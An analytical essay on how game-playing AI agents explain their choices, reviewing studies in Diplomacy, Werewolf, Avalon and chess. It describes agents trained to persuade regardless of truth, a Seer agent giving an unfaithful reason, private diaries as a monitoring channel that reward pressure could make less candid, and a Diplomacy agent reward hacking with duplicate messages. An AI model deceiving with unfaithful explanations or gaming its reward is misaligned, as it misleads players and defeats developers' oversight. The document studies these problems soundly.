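Most Diplomacy players have interests that partly overlap. In that case, according to Crawford and Sobel, the sender in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range is the true one. For example, let *x* be the strength of the Russian threat, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only Austria knows *x*. Italy wants to give an amount of help equal to *x*, and Austria wants *x* + 0.1. If Italy believed exact figures, Austria would always exaggerate by 0.1, so Italy can't believe them. But Austria can credibly say whether the threat is small or serious. If *a* is the boundary between the two, Italy responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. At the boundary, Austria must be indifferent between the two words, so the help it wants there has to lie halfway between Italy's two responses:

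a + 0.1 = ½ [ a/2 + (1 + a)/2 ]

This gives a = 0.3. Austria calls any threat below 0.3 small and receives 0.15 in help, and calls any other threat serious and receives 0.65. If Austria wanted at least 0.25 more help than Italy wanted to give, no boundary would work and Italy would again learn nothing from what Austria said. A vague reason may therefore be the most precise one a listener could believe, and pressing the agent for details would only produce details the listener should ignore.

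### Leaks, silence and reputation

Even a player with nothing to hide from its ally may lose by explaining itself fully, because the ally can pass the explanation on. In Avalon, opponents hear every explanation directly, because all discussion is public. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, recorded 20 games between people. The evil side won 13, nine of them by identifying Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil. Evil players who lied more often were better at identifying Merlin. The researchers suspect that Merlin's attempts to correct the lies gave the role away. Twenty games can't establish this, but it is plausible, because a player who gives good reasons for distrusting the right people probably knows something.

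Refusing to explain also gives information away. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a family of models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. An agent would fit these models if its designers forbade it to lie but let it decline to answer, and the other players knew the rule. Suppose it declined 10% of the time when its plan was friendly and 40% of the time when its plan was hostile. If Italy had thought the two kinds of plan equally likely, a refusal would raise the probability of a hostile plan to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. To give nothing away, the agent would have to refuse equally often in both cases, including many cases where an honest answer would have won it support.

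Repeated play can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose Austria and Italy face the Venice problem every turn, and that chance decides each time whether Austria is in a position to profit from taking Venice. Italy believes Austria until it catches it lying, and after that always brings its army home. An honest Austria earns 3 in the friendly turns and 1 in the others, an average of 2. An Austria that Italy no longer believes earns 1 every turn. A lie therefore gains 3 points now (4 instead of 1) and costs 1 point in each later turn. If δ is the probability that there will be another turn, honesty pays when

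δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 3

which means that δ must be at least 0.75. In other words, Austria has to expect at least three more turns with Italy.

Reputation discourages Austria from lying to Italy only if Italy finds out about the lie. Italy will discover a lie about Venice as soon as the players reveal their orders. But if Austria says it moved its fleet because it was afraid of Turkey, no later order will show whether that was the reason. Reputation therefore discourages false promises much more than false explanations. Its effect also weakens as the end of the game approaches.

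### How language models respond to one another's messages

The theory assumes that listeners work out why a speaker might be saying something, but people and language models don't always do this. In the persuasion experiment by Duffy and colleagues, Turkey had to win over six hostile powers. It would have wanted better relations whatever its plans were, so a careful listener should have ignored every approach equally. Instead, lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason.

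This doesn't show that true explanations are useless. The prompt for the "reason" method told Turkey to persuade the other powers to turn against each other or towards Turkey, so its arguments may not have been sincere. The prompt also warned that the other powers would be expecting manipulation. An attempt counted as a success if a power stopped labelling Turkey an enemy after one round of talks, whether or not it then helped Turkey on the board. Duffy and colleagues report that lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Results also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini could hardly change any power's stance by ordinary persuasion.

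The Werewolf study *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* measured how 40 open models changed their suspicions after 1,224 messages, with each change scored from −3 to +3. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did better when they distrusted the accuser, and only then took the accuser's motives into account. If a werewolf they distrusted accused somebody, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.47).

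Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how messages affect play in a security dilemma. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The best result for an agent is to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. Each of four models played 20 games under each set of conditions. When the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew there would be exactly ten periods, every game did. We would expect this if a reputation is worth having only when there are future periods in which to use it.

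When the agents could also send public messages, and again didn't know the length of the game, the rate of war fell to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and trust. But the agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards. There were 51 first-period wars without messages and 33 with them, and one later war in each condition. The reasons the agents gave each other therefore can't have caused the drop, because almost all of it occurred before they could read them. Perhaps the prospect of talking made the agents more peaceful, or writing a friendly message made them choose a friendly action to match.

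Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested pairs of small models in four repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models played ten rounds, with or without sending each other one sentence before each choice. They switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Both models also chose the cooperative action more often when they exchanged messages.

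Much of this probably happened because messages reduced needless switching between actions. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents run on Qwen 2.5 changed their action after every round, even in games where this made no sense. The researchers then replayed choices with different text in place of the partner's message. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon 3, the reductions were 4.4 and 4.8 points, so the unrelated text worked just as well. A change in play after an explanation therefore doesn't show that the agent understood it.

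### Speakers trained to persuade

If listeners are this easy to influence, developers can train an agent to take advantage of it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, did so for Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf. (In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and plans around the follower's response. Here the leader is whoever is speaking and the follower is whoever speaks next.) For each message in a training set, their method works as follows:

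1. A large language model lists three replies the speaker would like to hear from the next player, and three it would not.
2. The large model drafts a message.
3. A smaller model, the one being trained, rewrites the draft in several ways.
4. Another model plays the next player and calculates how likely each of the six replies would be after each version.

The reward for a version *u* is

R(u) = Σ log P(wanted reply | u) − Σ log P(unwanted reply | u)

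and training makes versions with above-average rewards more likely. The formula has no term for whether the message is true, or for whether it gives the speaker's real reason. Cicero's language model, by contrast, wrote from the moves its planner had actually chosen.

Over three passes through the training data, the similarity score between the next player's actual reply in Werewolf and the replies the speaker wanted rose from 0.53 to 0.73. In Avalon, rewriting the messages of a basic agent raised its win rate from 16.0% to 30.9% on the evil side and from 70.5% to 73.1% on the good side. Sixteen volunteers also each played five games of Werewolf with the agents. They voted against the strongest existing agent an average of 0.54 times per game, compared with 0.39 times when the trained model rewrote its messages.

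In one of the Werewolf games, the agent was the Seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and it had learned that Player 5 was a werewolf. Its draft said so, but the trained model replaced this reason with an argument that Player 5's "quick, silent agreement" with another player in the previous day's discussion had looked suspicious. The next speaker found this convincing and promised to vote against Player 5.

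Player 5 had in fact agreed with the other player and was a werewolf. The Seer had a good reason to stay hidden, since the werewolves would have wanted to kill it that night. So the message was grounded, persuasive and good for the village, but the explanation in it was unfaithful. The other villagers couldn't have known this, but a developer could find out by comparing the message with the draft.

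The list of wanted replies helps a developer understand why the model tends to write as it does, because it makes the intended effect of every training message explicit. It is less useful for explaining messages in a real game, since the agent doesn't draw up a list while playing. Zhang and colleagues generated one afterwards for their examples, so it can't have influenced the messages in them. Jin and colleagues' design leaves a better record. Before each message, a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks a tactic, such as "Honest Evidence" or "Deceptive Accusation", and a language model writes the message to fit. The label is part of what produced the message, though it doesn't show why the policy chose that tactic.

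### A private channel for the real reason

To keep an agent's real reasons from the other players, a designer could ask for them privately and let the agent say what it likes to the others. Stepputtis and colleagues gave their human Avalon players a private channel like this. After sending a message, a player could choose a label for the strategy or motivation behind it. The instructions promised that the other players wouldn't see the label, "so don't worry about saying that you potentially lied about something!"

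The eight labels, which included "logical deduction", "suggestion" and "critique/opposition", are too broad to explain much. Merlin criticising a suspect and the Assassin framing an innocent player could both truthfully choose "critique/opposition". Players also chose the label after writing the message, and they could skip it. But separating the audiences is a good idea, and the private diaries in Duffy and colleagues' software do the same for language models.

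The argument for trusting an AI in such a channel is that it has no incentive to lie there. Austria lies to Italy to change what Italy does, and a false entry in a diary that Italy can't read wouldn't do that. An agent that relies on its diary when it writes its orders may even need its entries to be accurate, whereas human players don't need to label their messages accurately if they never see the labels again.

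However, if nothing depends on the entry, an invented reason serves the agent as well as an accurate one, and a model that has learned to write persuasively for other players may keep doing so in private. The model may also lack access to its reasons. Chupilkin's agents filled in a private field for their reasoning, but the prompt listed it after the action and the message, so a model that followed that order would have written its reasoning after making its choice. Chupilkin warns against treating these entries as "transparent windows into cognition".

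The developer also reads the agent's private diary. Suppose the agent writes there that it promised to leave Venice alone so that it could take it, and the developer responds by lowering its reward. Because the entry affects the reward, training will make such entries rarer, whether or not the agent plays differently. The agent then has the same conflict of interest in its diary as in its public messages. A developer who wants candid entries should keep them from affecting the reward, even indirectly through people or models that read the diary while scoring the agent.

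Developers could test candour by giving an agent a secret motive, such as a bonus for weakening Italy, and checking whether it mentions the motive in its private diary while hiding it from Italy. This would catch an agent that conceals a motive it was given, but not one that is unaware of a habit it picked up in training. A diary is more reliable about plans than about motives, because the agent may need the plans when it writes its orders.

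## Explanations as a means of finding faults

A developer can look for faults in an agent without asking it for its reasons. The developer can search records of its games for habits that are new, strange or harmful to its results, then look for the cause in the training, the instructions or the game software. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a language model learning full-press Diplomacy. They produced dozens of descriptions of how its behaviour changed during training, then tested whether the descriptions were useful.

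### The training runs

Yan and colleagues trained the model, Qwen3-235B, twice on games played in the software built by Duffy and colleagues. Its rewards kept improving in one run and levelled off in the other. Each run had 25 steps of 128 games, which made 6,400 games across both runs. The training cost about $30,000.

The agent acted by calling tools. It could look up the board, list legal orders, send messages, submit orders, write and read a diary, and end the current phase of the game. It earned or lost points as follows:

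- 1 point for each supply centre gained, and −1 for each one lost
- 0.2 points for each centre above its starting number
- 0.02 points for each message sent while players were planning moves, with a penalty of 0.05 in the phases for retreats and adjustments
- −0.1 points for a badly formed tool call

The message bonus was meant as a small incentive to talk. But sending 50 messages earned 1 point, as much as capturing a supply centre, and the reward did not depend on the messages' content.

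### Two ways to read thousands of games

Each game's record is about 50,000 tokens long, so nobody could read every one. Yan and colleagues used two automatic methods to find out what had changed.

The first method uses a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads text, its internal activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, *x*. In the basic design, the autoencoder turns this into a much longer list,

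z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network learns to rebuild *x* from *z* while keeping most of *z* at zero. Each entry in *z* is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as royal titles.

Yan and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with about 262,000 features that was built for Gemma 3, not for the model they were training. They ran Gemma on the game records in overlapping chunks, kept only its activity on the text the agent had written, and looked for features that became more or less active during training. Another language model then read the passages that activated each of these features, described what they had in common, and rated how interesting the feature was.

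Many features meant little on their own, so a language model sorted the more interesting ones into groups. One group of four features, including one for "empire" and one for royal titles, led to the hypothesis that the agent increasingly talked like Napoleon.

These features show how Gemma represents Qwen3's text, not what happened inside Qwen3 as it wrote, so they can't reveal the agent's reasons. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) gets closer to those reasons because it trains autoencoders on a model's own activations and uses them to estimate whether the model is exploiting a flaw in its reward, but this method still only identifies a type of behaviour.

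In the second method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised a sample of the games, then summarised the summaries for each training step. Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and proposed 14 hypotheses, mostly about longer stretches of play. One was that the agent increasingly offered peace just before attacking, and another was that it became more hostile to Germany.

### Ratings and usefulness

Three developers who had worked on the training software rated 54 of the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether each one was clear and whether it was worth exploring. They liked the hypotheses from summaries best.

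Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped tell early training from late training. They showed language models from three families two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five steps and one from the last five, and asked which came earlier or later. They asked again with a hypothesis added. They also gave a similar test to 32 people.

| Source of hypotheses | Developers found them helpful | Developers found them clear | Significantly helped the automated judges | Raised people's accuracy |
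|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |

The hypotheses that the developers liked best did worst in the automated test. This is partly because the test used excerpts of 250 tokens, which are too short to show some of what the summaries described. A reader who sees a peace offer but not the attack that follows can't tell that the offer was deceptive.

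Yan and colleagues also chose the excerpts in a way that made the test easier for the features. If the hypothesis said a behaviour increased, they picked a late excerpt in which the feature was active and an early excerpt at random. Suppose the agent had talked like Napoleon in 2% of excerpts throughout training. A judge who was wrongly told that this behaviour increased would usually see Napoleon only in the late excerpt and answer correctly. The test therefore partly measures whether a judge can recognise the behaviour, so a false hypothesis could pass.

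Yan and colleagues did compare this with picking both excerpts at random. The average gain in accuracy was about the same either way, at 7 to 8 percentage points for features and 8.3 for hypotheses from summaries. They also counted keywords, which confirmed some of the trends, including the one about Napoleon. So at least some of the changes were real, though the average gain was much smaller than the 47 points they report for the Napoleon hypothesis.

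People's accuracy varied widely with the hypothesis they were given. Without one, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The best hypothesis from a grouped feature, that the agent increasingly used phrases such as "my territory" and "your domain", raised accuracy by 52 points. The worst, about writing to other players in foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, and several of the pairs people saw contained no foreign language. Among the hypotheses from summaries, the one about hostility to Germany raised accuracy by 41 points, and one about the agent's difficulties with its tools lowered it by 48.

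These figures are imprecise because the 277 answers are split across 18 hypotheses, with and without help, which leaves an average of about eight answers per hypothesis in each condition. If people guessed at random, their accuracy over eight answers would typically be about 18 percentage points away from 50%. Even useless hypotheses would seem to raise accuracy about half the time, so 7 out of 12 is weak evidence that grouped features help people in general.

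Three of the 18 hypotheses said that something became less common, and people who saw these were right at most 25% of the time. They may have mixed up the direction, since they had to treat the excerpt with more of the behaviour as the earlier one. This might be worth testing, because it would mean that part of the problem was the wording and not the content.

### Two faults in the training

A training run can go wrong for some time before the reward shows it. Yan and colleagues compared the run that worked with the one that stalled, using 20 features to guess which run each game came from. They scored the guesses on the same scale as the probes in *Why2Speak*, where 0.5 is chance. The score rose above 0.8 at step 6, but the two runs' rewards stayed similar until step 9.

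The difference came mainly from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase. Only the agent in the good run learned to use this tool. This finding is useful because a developer could try to fix the problem, for instance by rewriting the tool's description. Nobody tried this, so we don't know whether it would have rescued the bad run.

This also doesn't prove that the method predicts failure, because Yan and colleagues had only one failed run and one successful run, and already knew which was which. Two successful runs might also become easy to tell apart by step 6, for reasons that don't matter. A simple count of how often the agent ended a phase would presumably have shown the same difference, but the advantage of the features is that nobody had to think of counting that tool beforehand.

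The second fault appeared in the good run. Late in training, the agent began sending duplicate messages, which makes sense since each one earned it 0.02 points. But it also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues noticed the messages through a feature, then found the diary entries while investigating by hand. A search for repeated text confirmed both.

They describe this as reward hacking that spread to a similar but unrewarded action. This fits the earlier argument that rewarding outcomes reinforces everything in a successful attempt. However, the agent may have become more repetitive in general, and the training had no term to keep it close to the original model. To separate these explanations, a developer could retrain the agent without the message bonus and check whether it still writes duplicate diary entries.

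### Using the hypotheses as advice

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they had found improved play in Diplomacy. They had the untrained Qwen3 model play France with ten hypotheses added to its instructions, each with three examples from the training games. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as a gain of 14.2%.

They report a *t* value of 2.91 and a *p* value of 0.006 for this difference. We can check the first figure. If the spreads they give, 8.06 with the hypotheses and 2.24 without, are standard deviations, then for *n* games in each condition

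t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √(8.06²/n + 2.24²/n)

With 20 games per condition, this gives 2.91, the published value. But according to the paper, there were 20 games in total, ten in each condition, which would give about 2.06. The *p* value would be between about 0.05 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold. Either the description of the experiment or the test is wrong.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the ten behaviours caused the improvement in training. The agent without the hypotheses got no extra advice, and Duffy and colleagues had found that a few aggressive lines in the instructions can change how a model plays. Some of the advice was also plain strategy, such as putting pressure on Germany. That advice and the advice about taking risks match hypotheses from the summaries, although Yan and colleagues attribute all ten to the grouped features. A better comparison would give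 the agent without the hypotheses advice of similar length from a different source.

One of the ten items told the agent to reflect on its own manipulation in its diary. A developer who later read about manipulation there would be reading something the instructions had asked for, which may or may not have guided the agent's moves.

### People looking for faults in game agents

Other researchers have shown people agents with known faults and measured whether explanations helped them find the faults. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) used a faulty agent that played the arcade game Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, so its scores didn't reveal the fault. QUACK's audit likewise found faults that win rates didn't reveal.

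Sixty people watched a video of each agent and tried to pick the faulty one. They then saw 20 screenshots, each next to a changed version of the screen in which the agent would have acted differently, and tried again. For half of the people, a neural network generated the changed screens so that they stayed close to the originals. The other half saw the nearest match from 25 million real moments of play.

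| Explanation | Found the faulty agent before | Found the faulty agent after | Identified the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real screens | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had identified the fault before seeing the explanations. The generated screens helped because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them, which suggested that the ship's position made no difference to the agent. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways, for instance because the game had restarted, and people couldn't tell which difference mattered. The generated screens were therefore more useful, even though they were sometimes blurred or missing small objects. Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation", though the fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance.

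How people use an explanation also matters. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested After-Action Review for AI, a procedure based on the US Army's debriefings after training exercises. The agent played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. It chose its moves by building a tree of possible actions, the opponent's replies and the situations it expected to follow. The researchers showed part of this tree to 65 people who knew strategy games but had never studied AI.

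The tree contained ten errors. Most had arisen on their own, though the researchers made some larger so that people could notice them. In one, the agent expected to face two new enemy units called immortals, though the enemy's only suitable building could produce just one. In another, it predicted that it would almost certainly win after building one marine and almost certainly lose after building two.

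Both groups saw the same tree, and one could explore it freely. The other followed the review procedure, in which participants said what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They also went through the tree one row at a time and could label the problems they found.

| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
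| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified an error | 18% | 12% |

(The last row is approximate, because one report could cover several errors.)

The review group did better on every error. Khanna and colleagues say the group was almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but this figure is a ratio of odds. The average share of errors the group found was about three times as high. The group also spent more time on the task, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the questions. The group still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, even though the researchers had cut the tree down to a part that contained all of them.

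People could find these errors because the tree was part of how the agent chose its moves and contained predictions they could compare with the rules of the game. In earlier work on the same procedure, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that people used this type of explanation to show that the agent's predictions were false. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) argues that people may be able to find a flaw in one step even if they can't follow all of the agent's reasoning and it plays better than any human.

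Someone debugging an agent may also want to ask questions instead of reading a fixed explanation. *ASQ-IT* (2023) tested this with 13 people and a simulated driving agent that was built to change its behaviour after a certain event, for example by trying to hit other cars. Some people could search for moments in the agent's driving, while others watched a fixed set of highlights. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who watched the highlights made more correct guesses at first, and that the search tool helped only once people had a guess to check.

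### Finding faults in language-model agents

Language-model agents create a different problem for debuggers, because there is so much text to read. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of systems in which several such agents work together. One said she often had to work out for herself whether the agents had done what they planned, because the logs didn't record it. The researchers built a tool that summarises the overall plan, the steps in it and the detailed operations, and lets the developer move between these levels. Twelve developers found more failures, with less mental effort, using the tool than using the detailed logs alone.

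This seems to conflict with the Diplomacy study, where summaries did poorly, but the tasks were different. People in that study had to apply a general statement about training to two short excerpts. Developers using DiLLS could start from a summary of the case they were examining and open the part of the log it described.

*AgentStepper* (2026) found a similar benefit for agents that write software. Its debugger summarises each event in one sentence and shows every change the agent makes to the code. People identified the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger and 2 of 12 without it. These are small numbers, and people who already knew language-model agents generally did better. But the debugger gave people evidence of what the agent had done, which they could compare with what it was supposed to do.

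People may not make this comparison unless prompted. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants built and tested agents that operate websites. Most tried to understand an agent's behaviour by reading its stated reasoning, and only six looked at the inputs to its actions. One participant was surprised to find four items in a shopping cart instead of one. A developer who reads only a Diplomacy agent's diary could similarly miss a fault, for example if the diary records that Italy supported Austria but the software rejected the order.

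Explanations written by a second model need the same check. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) has a language model explain an agent's behaviour after a task, using notes on how the agent works and a log of what it observed and did. This can save a person from reading the log, but the explanation could give a reason that did not influence the agent.

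### When the agent's own account helps

An agent's account is most useful for finding faults when the account contains the mistake. If Italy promises support and its diary puts the supporting army in the wrong province, a developer can spot the error by comparing the diary with the board, and then start looking at how the agent reads positions. The diary doesn't have to give the whole reason for the promise, because an error in it is worth fixing anyway as long as the agent uses the diary.

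The account can also help a developer tell a bad plan from a plan that the agent failed to carry out. Suppose the agent in the stalled Diplomacy run had written in its diary that its turn was over, while the log showed that it had never ended the phase. The diary alone would have given a developer no sign of a problem, but the mismatch with the log would have been a good reason to check the tool that ends the phase.

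An explanation is much less help when the fault comes from the agent's training. None of the tools that Yan and colleagues describe let the agent look up its reward, so it probably couldn't have told them about the message bonus. If they had asked why it kept repeating itself, it might have said it wanted its allies to know it was serious. That would be a sensible reason, and a developer who believed it might add a notice confirming that each message had arrived, but the agent would probably go on sending duplicates.

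Rachum and colleagues propose to measure this sort of harm by scoring explanations on whether they lead to a successful repair. They plan to break an agent on purpose, give a coding agent an explanation method, and let it try to fix the fault. The score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where P is how well each version of the agent performs, and scores below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. For example, suppose a Diplomacy agent averages 8 supply centres when it works properly, 4 with the fault and 7 after the repair (invented numbers). The repair scores 0.75. If the coding agent had scored 0.5 with no explanation, the explanation would get credit for only the remaining 0.25.

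They published the proposal before they had results, but they predict that at least one method will do worse than no explanation for at least one fault. They expect this to happen when an explanation reports something true about the agent that isn't the cause of the problem, and so misleads the debugger. The sensible reason for repeating a message could also mislead them, and it would be harder to reject than an obvious falsehood.

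Developers can test some of an agent's explanations cheaply. If the agent blames a line in its instructions, they can remove the line and replay the position. A replay is less useful for a habit that came from the reward, because removing the message bonus doesn't change a model that is already trained. Developers would have to train the agent again. The two runs in the Diplomacy study cost about $30,000, so developers couldn't afford to test every plausible explanation this way.

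## Explanations as a means of teaching people

An explanation that would mislead a developer could still help someone learning Diplomacy, provided that it teaches them something true about the game.

It is hard to tell whether explanations teach people, because studies often merge three effects that each need a different experiment. Suppose a program tells a beginner playing Austria in Diplomacy to leave the fleet in Trieste, because Italy could otherwise take the city. The beginner may just do as the program suggests. The reason may also help the beginner judge the position better and, for example, turn down an Italian request to send the fleet away. Or it may still help a month later, when the beginner is playing France without the program and has to decide whether to leave a unit at home.

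| Effect | Experiment that measures it |
|---|---|
| Following advice | Record what people plan to do before they see the advice, then check whether they change their plans to match it |
| Playing better with the explanation in view | Compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the recommended move |
| Playing better once it is gone | Remove all help and test people on new positions, alongside others who practised for as long without explanations |

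Participants in Orner and colleagues' studies could see the numbers while they compared moves and messages, so the studies can't show whether anyone played better afterwards.

### Advice during games of Diplomacy

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. Pholus suggests the orders and messages Cicero would choose in the player's place, and updates its suggestions whenever the player sends a message. It doesn't give reasons, so the study tested recommendations rather than explanations.

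Forty-one people took part in 12 games, with two to five people in each. The novices had never played Diplomacy and didn't know the rules, while the veterans came from online Diplomacy sites and tournaments. Games lasted about three hours, with ten minutes for each turn. Every turn, the software randomly gave each player no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both.

| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
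|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates don't measure how much the advice influenced people. A player can accept a move they had already planned, or reject a message and then write something similar. For example, when Pholus suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" On average, 80% of the novices' orders matched Pholus's at the start of a turn, and this overlap fell by 10% by the end. Gu and colleagues conclude that novices didn't follow the advice blindly. But we can't tell how much of the early overlap came from novices copying the advice rather than having the same ideas.

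The researchers then estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of supply centres a player gained or lost per turn, controlling for the player's country, the stage of the game and whether the player was a novice. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres per turn, or roughly one centre over 18 turns. Suggested moves were associated with a slight gain, and moves and messages together with a larger one. Players who saw only suggested messages did worse.

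This may be because the messages often suited Cicero's plans better than the player's. In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested feigning ignorance with replies such as "I thought you were lying". The player ignored this, asked Turkey for support, and kept Warsaw.

Gu and colleagues also say that advice brought novices up to the level of veterans. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated before the end, whereas three or four usually are. But there were no comparable games in which novices never had advice. The statistical model, as they describe it, also assumes that advice helps novices and veterans equally, so it can't show that novices gained more.

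Nobody tested the players after the advice had stopped, so we can't tell from the study whether they learned anything from it. The study's design would also tend to hide learning. A novice who learned something from the advice on a spring turn would still know it on the autumn turn, when the software might show no advice, and this would make playing without advice look better than it is. We could check whether players did better on turns without advice after they had seen more of it. However, novices also improve with practice, so we would need a comparison group that played without any advice.

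### Reasons compared with bare recommendations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, came closer to the experiment we need, using chess puzzles. People recruited online practised on up to ten puzzles that involved a fork (attacking two pieces at once) or a pin (stopping a piece from moving because that would expose a more valuable piece behind it). When they chose a wrong move, a program recommended the right one. One group saw only this recommendation. A second group also saw an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third group instead saw the recommendation with an informative reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everybody then tried up to five new puzzles without help.

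The score for each puzzle was

1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so someone who found the two correct moves in 30 seconds would score 0.129.

| What people saw in practice | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Move and empty reason | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Move and informative reason | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the practice puzzles, the group given empty reasons scored highest, and significantly higher than the group given only recommendations, even though the reasons added no information. Without help, the group that had been given empty reasons did worst. The group given informative reasons then did significantly better than that group, but its lead over the group given only recommendations wasn't statistically significant. For someone who made no mistakes, that lead would equal the difference between taking about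 30 seconds and taking about 41.

The result is also less certain than the table suggests. Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts, mainly to remove careless ones, and one of their criteria was failing to finish the puzzle. If the reasons affected how many people finished, these exclusions would distort the comparison. People also took the test in the same session as the practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasted. Still, people's own ratings would have been a worse guide than the test. The three groups were about equally satisfied, and people didn't rate the informative reasons as better explanations than the empty ones.

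*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) measured how well people played with an explanation in view. Thirty students solved puzzles from a chess book with no description, with the book's solution, or with a description that the language model o3 wrote from a chess engine's analysis. The researchers scored the final position by the student's estimated chance of winning. In the harder version of the test, the software considered the engine's three best replies at each of the opponent's turns and continued with the one the student answered worst.

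| Description | Opponent plays the engine's best reply | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| From the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description helped. The description from o3 worked better when the opponent played as expected, and the book's worked slightly better when the opponent didn't. But the descriptions could include the correct moves, and no student saw the moves alone, so we can't tell how much the explanation added.

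Cui and colleagues did make this comparison with language models as the players. On a different set of puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.851 with a bare list of the engine's moves and replies, and 0.813 with a description based on that list. With only the names of the relevant tactics, it scored 0.611. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, gained from the names alone, but much less than from the moves. Most of the benefit for these models came from the moves, but people might benefit more from the words, since a long list of branching moves is hard for them to read.

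Other recent work on chess explanations doesn't measure whether people learn from them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents Queen, a small language model that plays about as well as a typical grandmaster and explains its choices. The paper evaluates Queen by its playing strength, its results on tactical puzzles, and other language models' ratings of how coherent its explanations are. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found that explanations containing recognisable chess ideas weren't reliably more accurate, so learners can't safely trust an explanation because it uses familiar chess terms.

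### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of transfer, an attempt to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero without verbal explanations. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies.

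The researchers looked for concepts in the network's internal activity. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a weaker line that it had considered. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activity at one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activity after *t* moves of the weaker one. A concept is a list of weights *v* that satisfies

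v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every *t*

The method picks the *v* whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. It has to exclude the trivial solution in which every weight is zero. If AlphaZero preferred a line because that line avoided something, the method reverses the inequality.

This produced many candidates, and the researchers filtered them in two ways:

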